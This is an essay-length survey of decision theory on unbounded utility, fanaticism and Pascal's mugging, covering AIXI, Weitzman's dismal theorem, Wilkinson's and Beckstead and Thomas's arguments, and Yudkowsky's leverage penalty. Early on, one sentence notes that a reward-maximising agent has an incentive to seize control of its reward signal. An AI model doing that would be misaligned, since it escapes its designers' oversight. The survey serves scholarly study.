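AIXI, the ideal agent that uses a complexity prior over environments, avoids de Blanc's theorem because its rewards are limited. In each cycle it outputs an action and receives an observation and a reward. As Hutter defined it in 2000, AIXI considers every program that would have produced its history so far. It scores each policy by multiplying each program's prior weight by the total reward the policy would earn in that program's environment up to some horizon, and adding the results. It takes the first action of the best policy, then recalculates. If each reward is 0 or 1 and the horizon is 1,000 cycles away, the total reward cannot exceed 1,000 in any environment, so the sum exists. Hutter kept the agent's lifetime finite partly because the total reward might otherwise have no limit.

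An agent that values only a reward signal has an incentive to seize control of the signal. Partly for this reason, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) lets AIXI maximise other functions of its history. This requires a choice about how to value a history that breaks off. Some programs in AIXI's mixture predict a few observations and then nothing more, either because they stop or because they run forever without further output. No algorithm can identify and remove all of these programs, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1.

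One interpretation treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Utility must then be defined for finite histories as well as infinite ones. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches any real chance of death, and they propose treating it as ignorance instead. The mixture then describes a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among possible continuations. They value a policy with a Choquet integral, a kind of average that still works when probabilities don't add up to 1. Here it equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set would give.

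They illustrate the difference with a dangerous environment. Action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the environment stops before giving the reward. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^−t. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If stopping means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. If stopping means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation, which is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, because this environment has no lower reward. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses action 2.

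If rewards can be 0 but never negative, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. This has the same value as death, so the Choquet integral gives the same results as standard AIXI. The Choquet value can also be easier to approximate, because under certain conditions a program can approach it steadily from below. This isn't generally possible for the death version when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter accept that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

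Their agent still can't have unbounded utility. They require utility to be continuous, meaning that histories that agree with a given history for long enough must have nearly the same utility as it. Without this condition, there may be no best policy even when every expected utility is finite. In their example, an agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. It should press the button eventually, but it always does better by waiting one more step.

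Continuity also implies that utility is bounded, because the agent has only finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. Suppose utility were unbounded. Then it would have to be unbounded among the histories that share some particular first step. Among those, it would have to be unbounded among the histories that also share some particular second step, and so on. These steps form one endless history, and utility is unbounded among the histories that share any given number of its first steps. But continuity requires all histories that share a long enough beginning with this endless history to have nearly the same utility as it does, and its utility is finite.

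This rules out some simple goals. Suppose an agent values each day before a bell rings at one unit, and gives some fixed value to a history in which the bell never rings. Its utility function is unbounded, and a program can find histories with arbitrarily high utility, so de Blanc's 2009 theorem applies. The function isn't continuous, because the later the bell rings, the longer the history matches the one in which it never rings, yet its utility grows without limit. Wyeth and Hutter's agent can value many more things than AIXI could, but its utility is still bounded.

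### The dismal theorem

Economists have reached a similar result without considering programs. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people today should give up to provide one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. The answer depends on how much people consume then, because an extra unit is worth more to people who have less. In a common model its value is C^−η, where C is future consumption as a fraction of today's and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, which Weitzman considers plausible, halving C makes an extra unit four times as valuable.

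Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve whose spread is known. Very large losses are then so improbable that the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite. In practice, people must estimate the spread from limited observations. Averaging over the spreads that remain possible gives a Student-t distribution, which closely resembles a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. The probability of a fall of size x in the logarithm shrinks only like a power of x, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially with x.

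Suppose the power is 10. Between a fall of 10 and a fall of 20, the probability density drops by a factor of about 1,000, while the value of an extra unit rises by a factor of nearly 500 million. More observations raise the power, but an exponential eventually outgrows any power. The expected value is therefore infinite after any finite number of observations. A prior that gave large spreads much less probability would make the expected value finite, but it would then depend heavily on that prior.

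Weitzman's main example is climate sensitivity, how much the world eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. From 22 published studies, with an allowance for effects such as methane escaping from thawing permafrost, he put the chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming at about 5% and of more than 20°C at about 1%. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Those probabilities are far too large for a Pascal's mugging, but the infinity comes from much less likely outcomes, in which consumption falls almost to zero.

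To remove the infinity, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, which he links to how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation's collapse. His "dismal theorem" states that as the value placed on civilisation rises without limit, this minimum approaches zero and the expected value of an extra unit of consumption becomes infinite.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions do not cover many uncertain situations. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) gives a fuller version of his case. He points out that if zero consumption is infinitely bad, a society should be willing to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth is 10^−1,000,000. He thinks it is more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

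Nordhaus also argues that tails must be very fat to produce an infinity. He studied large falls in output since 1950 in 188 countries and found that their probability shrinks roughly as a power of their size, with exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5. If future consumption had tails like these, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption would be finite when η is 2. This is useful evidence about wars and economic collapses, but it can't settle whether the expected value is finite, because Weitzman's argument concerns disasters worse than any on record.

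Nordhaus's argument about climate sensitivity is stronger because it adds physical evidence. Antarctic ice cores show that temperature and carbon dioxide have risen and fallen together for 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, this relationship overstates how much carbon dioxide warms the planet. Nordhaus therefore treats the resulting figure, about 11°C per doubling, as an upper limit, and would cut off the distribution at around 12°C. He adds that the theorem alone can't guide policy, because an infinite expected loss gives no reason to choose one policy over another unless they differ in how likely they make the worst outcomes.

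Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of Nordhaus's critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount to avoid a climate catastrophe, and that limiting utility or cutting off the tail easily removes the infinity. But the result is still a very large number that depends on where one sets the limit or cutoff, and the data provide little basis for choosing that point. He also argued that even if warming has an upper limit, nobody knows how much harm it would do. With η at 2, a consumption floor at 1% of today's level limits the value of an extra unit to 10,000 times its value today, while a floor at 0.1% raises that limit to a million times.

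The bottom row of the first table has the same problem. If we cap its payoffs at 2³², or about 4.3 billion, the expected utility is about 268 million. If we cap them at 2⁶⁴, it is about 5.8 × 10¹⁷. The expected utility depends almost entirely on the cap.

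## The case for letting enormous payoffs decide

A choice between a sure gain and a single chance at a finite prize involves no infinite sums, so we can ask directly whether a large enough prize makes up for a low probability, however low. Most people think it doesn't. Some philosophers argue that it does, and their best arguments don't assume that anyone should multiply probabilities by payoffs.

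### What a fanatic believes

In *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), Wilkinson describes Dyson's Wager, a choice between two charities to which you could give $2,000. One distributes bednets and will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other funds research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that life in a universe with the right structure could go on thinking forever. Our universe probably lacks that structure, but there is a tiny chance, say 1 in 10^100, that your $2,000 would bring about a future with infinitely many happy lives. If you fund the research, it will almost certainly make no such difference, and someone you could have saved will die.

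Fanaticism is the thesis that a gamble like this can be the better option however small its chance of success. Wilkinson's definition uses only finite values:

*For any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V such that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for sure.*

The size of V can depend on ε and v, so a fanatic can turn down a particular long shot because its prize is too small. But a fanatic cannot hold that some probability is too small for any prize to justify the gamble. Fanaticism also doesn't specify how probable the mugger's story is. If that probability shrinks as fast as the threat grows, even a fanatic can keep the five dollars.

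Since the mugger threatens a loss, the relevant thesis is strictly the version of fanaticism about losses, which says that any chance, however small, of a large enough loss is worse than a given sure loss. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls this Negative Fanaticism and thinks it natural, though not logically necessary, to accept both this thesis and the one about gains, or neither.

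Expected utility theory implies fanaticism only if utility has no upper limit. The table compares four ways of valuing n lives saved.

| Utility of saving n lives | Lives needed, at a chance of one in a million, to beat one life for sure |
|---|---|
| n | more than a million |
| √n | more than a trillion |
| log(1 + n) | more than about 10^301,030 |
| n / (n + 1) | no number is enough |

The cautious people in the second and third rows would rather save 10 lives for sure than take a 50% chance of saving 20, but they are still fanatics. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), Beckstead and Thomas note that Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes, also implies fanaticism if utility is unbounded.

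Dyson's Wager has an infinite prize, so the definition doesn't apply to it directly. Extending the definition to the wager takes one more principle, that a gamble is better than any gamble it *stochastically dominates*. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a simple example. One option has a 50% chance of saving one life and a 50% chance of saving three, and the other has a 50% chance of saving one and a 50% chance of saving two. Both are certain to save at least one life and equally likely to save at least two, but only the first can save three. The principle that a dominating gamble is better is among the least controversial in decision theory.

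A 1 in 10^100 chance of infinitely many happy lives dominates the same chance of V happy lives, so a fanatic must fund the research. Any chance of an infinite payoff then beats every finite payoff, which Beckstead and Thomas call "infinity obsession". A fanatic can avoid this only by being certain that the infinite payoff is impossible, and an open-minded reasoner will rarely be certain of that. Fanaticism therefore leads to Pascal's original wager as well as the mugging.

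Many people reject fanaticism as absurd, but Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results show that people blur small probabilities together, but not that 1 in 10^100 deserves more weight than people give it. Some arguments for fanaticism also depend on intuitions about risk.

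Kowalczyk argues in *Saving Fanaticism* that the reluctance is often reasonable even if fanaticism is true. Suppose an expert tells you that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the expert's estimate could be off by 1 in 100 quadrillion either way, the expected number of lives saved could be anything from 0.25 to 2.25, so you can't be confident that donating is better than saving one life for sure. This uncertainty is a good excuse for people but doesn't apply to an ideal reasoner, which knows exactly what credence its evidence supports.

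### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas use a story to argue for fanaticism, or against its alternatives. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. You accept, and he offers another swap. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

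| Swaps | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.990 |
| 693 | 10^693 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 10^5,000 | 0.0067 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 × 10^−22 |

Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die that night. If every swap improves your ticket, and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), then the last ticket is better than the first. The devil could have started from any sure gain and continued to any probability above zero, so this reasoning leads to fanaticism in general.

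A few philosophers, notably Larry Temkin, deny that "better than" is transitive. If they are right, you could prefer each ticket to the one before it and still prefer the first to the last. But with those preferences, you would pay a small fee to exchange the last ticket for the first, and then accept the devil's swaps again. This is a *money pump*, a series of choices that each fit your preferences but together leave you certainly worse off than you could have been.

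In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the story by treating decision theory as a tool that fails when values are huge and that people can sometimes set aside without being irrational. That may be good advice for someone on their deathbed, who could sensibly stop at ten billion years, but it doesn't settle when a reasoner should stop. Wherever you stop, you turn down ten times as much life to avoid a 0.1% loss of probability, and a machine needs some rule for doing so.

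The remaining option is to reject one of the swaps. Rejecting the devil's tenfold increase is not enough, because he could offer a larger one. This option requires holding that, at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a 0.1% cut in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this view timidity and argue that it is harder to accept than it sounds. Suppose a raffle gives you a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone offers to raise the prize to 10,000 lives, but with a 1% chance, if you win, that the rescue partly fails and saves only 999. That seems a great improvement. The next offer raises the main prize to 100,000 lives and lowers the number saved in a partial failure to 998. After 1,000 such steps, you have a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives, and a failed rescue saves nobody. If every step was an improvement, then a large enough prize made up for cutting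 the probability from 10% to 9.9%.

Wilkinson also argues from scale. Suppose no prize at odds of one in a million is better than saving 1,000 lives for sure. If some prize at those odds is still better than saving *one* life for sure, then multiplying every payoff by 1,000 reverses the verdict, although the choice has the same structure. If instead no prize at those odds is better than even the smallest sure gain, then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one beats even the tiniest prize at the higher.

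Wilkinson finds both results absurd. But people who think utility has an upper limit already believe that scale matters, and people who ignore small probabilities already accept a sharp threshold. Wilkinson also concedes that someone could reject this kind of step-by-step reasoning, which philosophers call a spectrum argument, and consider that a minor drawback of avoiding fanaticism.

### Giving everyone the same chance

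Another argument starts from what each person stands to gain. Suppose a rescue depends on the roll of a ten-sided die, and you can choose one of three plans.

| | Die shows 1 | Die shows 2 | … | Die shows 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | saves one person | saves one person | … | saves one person |
| Plan B | saves the first pair | saves the second pair | … | saves the tenth pair |
| Plan C | saves all ten pairs | saves nobody | … | saves nobody |

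Plan B is better than Plan A because it saves two people instead of one, whatever the die shows. Plans B and C both give each of the 20 people in the pairs a 10% chance of rescue. If plans that give everyone the same chances are equally good, C is as good as B and therefore better than A. In that case, a 10% chance of saving 20 people is better than saving one for sure. With a million-sided die and a million pairs, the same reasoning favours a one in a million chance of saving two million people over saving one for sure. With groups of 1,001 instead of pairs, it favours a one in a million chance of saving all the groups over saving a thousand people for sure.

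Anteriority is the principle that makes B and C equally good. It is attractive because none of the 20 people has a reason to prefer one plan to the other. But it requires us to ignore how people's fates are linked. Under Plan B someone always survives, while under Plan C there is a 90% chance that nobody does. Anyone who dislikes long shots will probably think this matters and so reject the step from B to C.

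The Great Escape, a thought experiment about the end of life on Earth, supports the same objection without using small probabilities. A black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one of two starships to carry a few people to safety. Each ship works only if a particular theory of physics is true, and the two theories are equally likely. If the theory behind the first ship is true, the universe is so vast that it almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations. If the theory behind the second is true, we are probably alone. Everyone has the same chances whichever ship we build, so Anteriority implies that the choice doesn't matter. Yet it seems reasonable to build the second ship, because intelligent life will then probably survive somewhere whichever theory is true. Building the first leaves a 50% chance that the universe will probably contain no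 intelligent life.

In Kowalczyk's version of the argument, the riskier choice gives everyone a strictly better chance of rescue, not just an equal one. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. Your boat is certain to reach the small island but has only a 1/3 chance of reaching the large one. You don't know who is where, and each of the five is equally likely to be the one on the small island. If you head there, each person has a 1/5 chance of rescue, or 3/15. If you head for the large island, each has a 4/5 chance of being there and you have a 1/3 chance of reaching it, so each has a 4/15 chance of rescue. Heading for the large island is therefore better for all five. Learning who is on which island shouldn't change your decision, because it doesn't change how many people each choice would save in any given sea conditions. In general, the large island is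 the better choice whenever heading there would save more people on average.

Each individual in this case gets a better chance of survival, and none has to accept a smaller probability in exchange for a larger benefit. So even someone who lets individuals ignore tiny probabilities in their own lives can accept the argument, though it covers only rescues. The argument is still open to the objection about linked fates. Heading for the small island guarantees one survivor, and a person who cares about that guarantee may prefer it even though it gives each of the five a lower chance of survival.

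### Ancient Egypt

In population ethics, the Egyptology objection is a standard complaint against the view that we should maximize average well-being. On that view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since they count towards the average. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism faces a similar problem.

Suppose someone values n good lives at n / (n + 1), counting everyone who ever lives. If there are no other lives, this person prefers one extra life for sure (worth 0.5) to a 50% chance of three (worth 0.375). If history already contains 100 good lives, the preference reverses, because the sure option is worth about 0.99020 and the gamble about 0.99024. The right choice then depends on how many people lived well thousands of years ago. Wilkinson's principle of Background Independence rules this out by requiring that adding the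 same fixed amount of value to every outcome never changes which option is better.

Some non-fanatics satisfy Background Independence. In Russell's example, the utility of n happy lives is −2^−n, which gives −1, −1/2, −1/4 and so on, starting from n = 0. Utility never rises above zero, so no prize is large enough to justify every long shot. Adding a happy life to every outcome halves every utility, so the ranking of gambles stays the same. But for unhappy lives the scale runs −2, −4, −8 and so on without limit, so a tiny chance of enough misery outweighs any fixed loss. Russell proves that, given some further assumptions, Background Independence leads to fanaticism about gains, losses or both.

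Wilkinson's main argument is about a past that nobody knows much about. A simple version of the argument has only three possibilities. Your choice affects only the rows marked "safe" and "risky", and the past is the same either way.

| Good lives | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The past | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe option plus the past | 1 | 2 | 3 |
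| Risky option plus the past | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Both options give a total of at least 1 good life in every case. The safe option gives a 60% chance of a total of at least 2 and a 30% chance of 3, while the risky option gives 70% and 40%. The risky total therefore stochastically dominates the safe total. If a past we can't affect should make no difference, the risky option must also be better on its own. With a million and one possibilities for the past instead of three, the same method shows that a one in a million chance of 1,000,001 good lives is better than one good life for sure.

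In this table the past happens to be worst exactly when the gamble succeeds. Wilkinson's version avoids this coincidence by making the past independent of the gamble but extremely uncertain. Adding one life for sure makes the difference to whether a given total value is reached only if the past fell short of that total by one life or less. The gamble makes the difference if it succeeds and the past fell short by no more than its prize. When the past is uncertain enough and the prize is large enough, the gamble is more likely to make the difference for every total. A Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with much fatter tails, is uncertain enough. If the choice is between a one in a million chance of the prize and one life for sure, the distribution's spread needs to be about a million lives.

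A non-fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance must then choose the gamble because of uncertainty about ancient Egypt, though without that uncertainty the gamble would be no better than the sure thing. Wilkinson makes this stranger by moving the case to the Indus Valley civilisation, about which people know less. Suppose years of excavation could reveal exactly how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley. Background Independence implies that, whatever the amount, the non-fanatic would then judge the gamble no better than the sure thing. The non-fanatic knows this before excavating, but must still choose the gamble until the excavation is done.

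### When there are infinitely many outcomes

These arguments rest on plausible principles, but Russell shows that some of the principles contradict each other once a gamble can have infinitely many outcomes. His example uses lottery W, a St Petersburg game played for lives. You toss a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at 2 lives and doubles with each extra toss. Two other lotteries, X and Y, also depend on one toss of a bonus coin.

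| Bonus coin | W | X | Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | w | 1 | 2w − 1 | 2w |
| Tails | w | 2w − 1 | 1 | 2w |

Here w is the number of lives W pays. X gives 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8, and so on, and Y has the same probabilities. Each of these payoffs is one life fewer than W's payoff with the same probability, so W stochastically dominates both X and Y. If what happens in distant places never matters, W here and another W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But X and Y together always give 2w lives, the same as two copies of W with the same tosses. So two copies of W would have to be better than something that always gives the same number of lives.

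Kowalczyk finds the same problem in the argument from individual chances. In one case, an endless row of people are in danger. One plan saves the first person with probability 1/3, the first two with probability 2/9, the first four with probability 4/27, and so on. The other saves only the second person with probability 1/3, only the next two with probability 2/9, only the next four with probability 4/27, and so on. The first person is certain to survive under the first plan and certain to die under the second. Everyone else is twice as likely to survive under the first plan. Yet each possible number of survivors is equally likely under both plans, so it is hard to see how the first can be better overall.

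A fanatic can reply by restricting the principles to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The restricted principles are consistent, and they are enough for the table about the past, which uses only such gambles. Russell doubts that there is a good reason to accept the restricted version. If unaffected events are irrelevant because we can't affect them, they should be irrelevant in infinite cases too, but stochastic dominance shows that they aren't. Kosonen discusses a different restriction, which is to ignore distant events only when they are probabilistically independent of the choice. This excludes W, X and Y, whose results depend on the same tosses, but still supports Wilkinson's argument from the uncertain past.

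Kowalczyk defends the finite restriction by comparing it to counting. Galileo noticed that there seem to be fewer square numbers than whole numbers, since many whole numbers aren't squares. But each whole number has exactly one square, so the two collections can be paired off one to one. Both ways of comparing sizes work for finite collections, and nobody distrusts them there just because they conflict for infinite ones. Kowalczyk suggests that "better" may also have several equally good extensions to infinite cases, and that fanaticism is true under all of them.

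This is a reasonable defence of fanaticism as a claim about simple gambles. It is less useful to an ideal reasoner with a complexity prior, which never faces a simple gamble and so needs to know which of the extensions to use.

### A gamble better than any of its prizes

The main cost of fanaticism also appears in infinite cases. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic must prefer some gambles to every prize they could pay. Start with one life saved for sure. Fanaticism guarantees a prize so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than that. It also guarantees a second prize so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the first prize for sure, and so on. For someone who values each life equally, these prizes are large enough:

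| Toss on which the coin first lands heads | Probability | Lives saved | Sure gain that this chance alone beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 105 | 13 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1,681 | 105 |

One gamble can combine all the rows, continued forever. It is better than 3 lives for sure, because it includes a 1/4 chance of 13 lives and other good outcomes, and better than 13 lives for sure, because it includes a 1/8 chance of 105. The same reasoning applies to every row, so the gamble is better than each of its possible results. Beckstead and Thomas call it a generalised St Petersburg gamble. A fanatic who doesn't maximise expected value can construct one too, with larger prizes.

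Suppose you hold a ticket for one such gamble and a friend holds one for an independent copy. Before either of you plays, the tickets are equally good. But once your friend plays, whatever they win, they would rather have your unplayed ticket.

Russell's result undermines Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley. That argument assumes a principle Russell calls Negative Reflection: if one option would be no better than another whatever you learned, it is no better now. Russell shows that this principle is incompatible with fanaticism and stochastic dominance together. The ordinary St Petersburg game pays 2, 4, 8 and so on, while an independent improved game pays 3, 5, 9 and so on. Whatever you learn the improved game has paid, the amount is finite, so a fanatic who values each life equally would rather have an unplayed ticket for the ordinary game. By Negative Reflection, the improved game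 is therefore no better than the ordinary one. But it stochastically dominates the ordinary one, so it must be better. A fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance therefore has to give up Negative Reflection, which Wilkinson used to argue for fanaticism.

### Paying to keep what you have

Kosonen turns the same two games into a money pump. Suppose the fanatic starts with a ticket for the improved game and knows that two offers are coming:

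1. Before the game, the fanatic can pay $50 to prevent any later offer.
2. If the fanatic doesn't pay, the game takes place. The fanatic sees the prize and can then pay $100 to exchange it for a ticket to a new ordinary game.

The fanatic reasons backwards from the end of the game. Any prize it wins will be finite, so it will then prefer an unplayed ticket, even at a cost of $100. For example, it will exchange a prize of 1,025 lives for a ticket that has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing better. It therefore pays $50 now to keep the improved game, because refusing would leave it with the ordinary game and $100 less. It could have kept the improved game for nothing by turning down both offers.

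One reply is that a rational agent should make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. The fanatic would plan to refuse both offers and then keep whatever prize it won. A machine that could bind its future choices would escape the pump this way. Without that ability, it would have to keep the prize while believing the exchange was better, and it is unclear why an earlier plan should override its present preferences.

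Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that failures like this in infinite cases need not show that an agent is irrational. A fanatic can agree, and blame the bad result on being unable to coordinate infinitely many possible later choices. This is probably the best reply for someone already convinced by the arguments from finite cases. But accepting it means giving up the idea that a rational agent can always avoid paying for what it could have had for free.

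By de Blanc's theorem, an ideal reasoner with a complexity prior and an unbounded, computable utility function faces, in every choice it makes, an expected utility sum that does not converge, as in the St Petersburg game. A fanatic therefore can't avoid the problem by saying that nobody will ever offer a real St Petersburg ticket, though that may be true of casinos.

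## The view that probability must fall as the payoff grows

Even a fanatic can refuse the mugger if the prior falls at least as fast as the payoff rises. If a promise of N lives has a probability of 1/√N, it is worth √N lives in expectation, so the mugger can make paying worthwhile by raising N. At 1/N the promise is always worth one life, and at 1/N² it is worth less as N grows. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an online essay, argues for 1/N because, with a faster fall, an agent might accept 2,000 requests for a penny, each with a small reward, yet reject a single request for $20 with the same total reward. But 1/N has the same fault, since 2,000 small promises are then worth 2,000 lives and one large promise is worth only one. The agent can avoid this by judging the whole series of promises together, but then it needs some other reason to choose 1/N.

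### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason why the probability should fall in a comment on *Pascal's Mugging*. He suggested assuming that states in which many people get hurt correlate weakly with what a random person claims to be able to bring about. Yudkowsky recognized the strength of this argument when another commenter called it provable. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's lives, so someone else must decide the fate of nearly all of them.

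*Pascal's Muggle* gives a numerical example. Suppose at most 10 people share responsibility for any one event, and at most 10 events decide any one person's fate. Each person's fate then has at most 100 deciders, so a population of N contains at most 100N pairs of a decider and a person whose fate they decide. Someone who decides the fate of X people is the decider in X of those pairs, so at most 100N/X people, or a fraction 100/X of the population, can be in that position. A reasoner that thinks it could equally well have been anyone should therefore assign a prior of at most 100/X to being one of them. The prior times the payoff of X lives is then at most 100 lives, however many lives the mugger names.

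A passer-by who overhears the offer should be about as doubtful as the person who receives it, because standing next to someone with so much power is also very rare in a population that large.

Philosophers dispute the step from a fraction of the population to a credence. Suppose there are two equally probable worlds. In the small one, one of 100 people hears a false offer from a mugger. In the large one, one of a trillion people hears a true offer. You have just heard an offer. The self-sampling assumption weights each world by the share of its people who have your experience, which makes the small world ten billion times more probable than the large one. Under the self-indication assumption, the number of such people matters instead, so the worlds remain equally probable and the penalty disappears. Philosophers have not settled which assumption is right.

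The penalty depends on the first rule, which has other consequences. One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that anyone who modifies their prior in Hanson's way would have to accept the Doomsday Argument. According to that argument, humanity probably doesn't have a vast future, because we would be strangely early if it did. Anyone who thinks this is a bad way to predict the future has a reason to distrust the leverage penalty too.

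### Why an early human can overcome it

A leverage penalty might seem to forbid anyone from believing that they could affect the distant future. Yudkowsky shows that it doesn't, using the universe as it appears to be. The galaxies within reach contain about 10^80 atoms, which he very loosely converts into 10^80 possible centuries of life. About 10^11 humans have lived so far, and between them they may decide whether that future happens. If 10^11 people share the responsibility, and 10 events can decide each fate, the prior for being in their position is

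10^11 × 10 / 10^80 = 10^−68

It would take about 226 bits of evidence to raise this probability to even odds. Yudkowsky estimates that the eyes send the brain about a megabit per second, so 226 bits arrive in less than a thousandth of a second. Not all of that data is evidence, but the experience of looking around a room on Earth would be extremely rare among the other 10^80 life-centuries, and that is enough to convince you that you are an early human.

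If later civilisations simulate their ancestors, and 10^20 simulated people have your experiences for every real one, your expected influence shrinks by a factor of 10^20 but remains large. The leverage penalty doesn't require you to believe in these simulations when the stakes are only 10^80.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to people who try to prevent human extinction. If only 10^4 people ever make a major contribution to a project that saves the future, being one of them is 10^7 times rarer than being an early human, which adds only about 23 bits of improbability. Someone who dismisses such a person's hopes as too improbable should be far more troubled by the 226 bits against being an early human. Yudkowsky also warns against accepting a small prior at face value while explaining away all the evidence that could raise it, because a person who does that can't learn that they matter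 even when they do.

### Pascal's Muggle

For much larger payoffs, the penalty produces a reasoner that Yudkowsky calls Pascal's Muggle. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The Muggle's prior that he can do this is about one in a googolplex, so the Muggle refuses. The mugger then tears open the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. He also offers to rearrange the planets and wait for observatories to confirm it.

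The Muggle still refuses to pay. It is willing to believe that the mugger runs the simulation, but remains certain that he won't save a googolplex people in return for the money. Overcoming a prior of one over a googolplex would take about 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence. The chance that the Muggle's neurons have randomly rearranged themselves to fake the whole scene will always be greater than that, so the prior has almost the same effect as a prior of zero.

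The problem also arises without a mugger. In Yudkowsky's second example, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to run about a googolplex lives. People alive today can affect whether those descendants exist, so the Muggle rejects the equations. A petabyte is only about 10^16 bits, so no feasible amount of data would change its mind.

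This is a serious objection to any rule that simply lowers the probability of theories with large consequences. Hanson's version leaves the physicist another option, because it lowers the probability of her position rather than that of the equations. She can accept the equations if she becomes almost certain that the googolplex people will never exist, or that she is living in a simulation. But this repeats the Doomsday Argument, since she would be predicting humanity's failure solely from how large its success could be.

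### How much evidence a lifetime can carry

Yudkowsky's ceiling of 10^(10^26) to 1 on the evidence a human brain can receive assumes a century of data at a megabit per second, with at least a one in a trillion chance of error in each bit. In fact, these assumptions imply a much lower limit. A century lasts about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so the senses deliver about 3.2 × 10^15 bits. A bit with that error rate can favour a hypothesis by a factor of at most 10^12. Multiplying all these factors together gives

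(10^12)^(3.2 × 10^15) ≈ 10^(3.8 × 10^16)

Yudkowsky's exponent is more than two billion times larger, but he offered it as an absurdly generous maximum, so the lower figure strengthens his point.

| | Odds, as a power of ten |
|---|---|
| Needed to believe you are an early human | 68 |
| A century of human senses, from the assumptions above | 3.8 × 10^16 |
| Yudkowsky's stated ceiling | 10^26 |
| One such bit from every atom in the observable universe | 1.2 × 10^81 |
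| Needed to overcome a prior of one over a googolplex | 10^100 |

Unlimited computing power wouldn't help an ideal reasoner here, because the reasoner can't extract more evidence than its senses supply. Even a machine that used every atom in the visible universe as a sensor couldn't gather enough evidence to be convinced that a googolplex lives were at stake.

### Paying in proportion to the evidence

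Yudkowsky later noticed that the Muggle might hand over the money anyway. Let L be the likelihood ratio of the evidence, and suppose the prior for power over N people is 1/N. After the evidence, the probability is about L/N. Multiplied by N lives, this gives

(L/N) × N = L lives

If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is telling the truth, then paying five dollars saves a billion lives in expectation. The Muggle pays, although it still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. It would pay just as readily if he had promised 3↑↑↑4 lives instead of 3↑↑↑3, because the promised number cancels out of the calculation.

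This is much better behaviour than ignoring the sky, and it doesn't require assuming that the chances of helping and harming exactly offset each other. Yudkowsky still found it suspiciously clever. He disliked the idea of an agent that pays while believing its payment has a 10^9/3↑↑↑3 probability of doing any good, and he would rather revise his prior.

A more practical difficulty is that the mugger's words are themselves evidence. Suppose one stranger in a million would make this offer falsely, while a real lord of the simulation would be sure to make it. Hearing the offer then favors the mugger's claim by a likelihood ratio of a million. With a leverage penalty alone, five dollars would save a million lives in expectation, and the reasoner ought to pay even before any sign appears in the sky.

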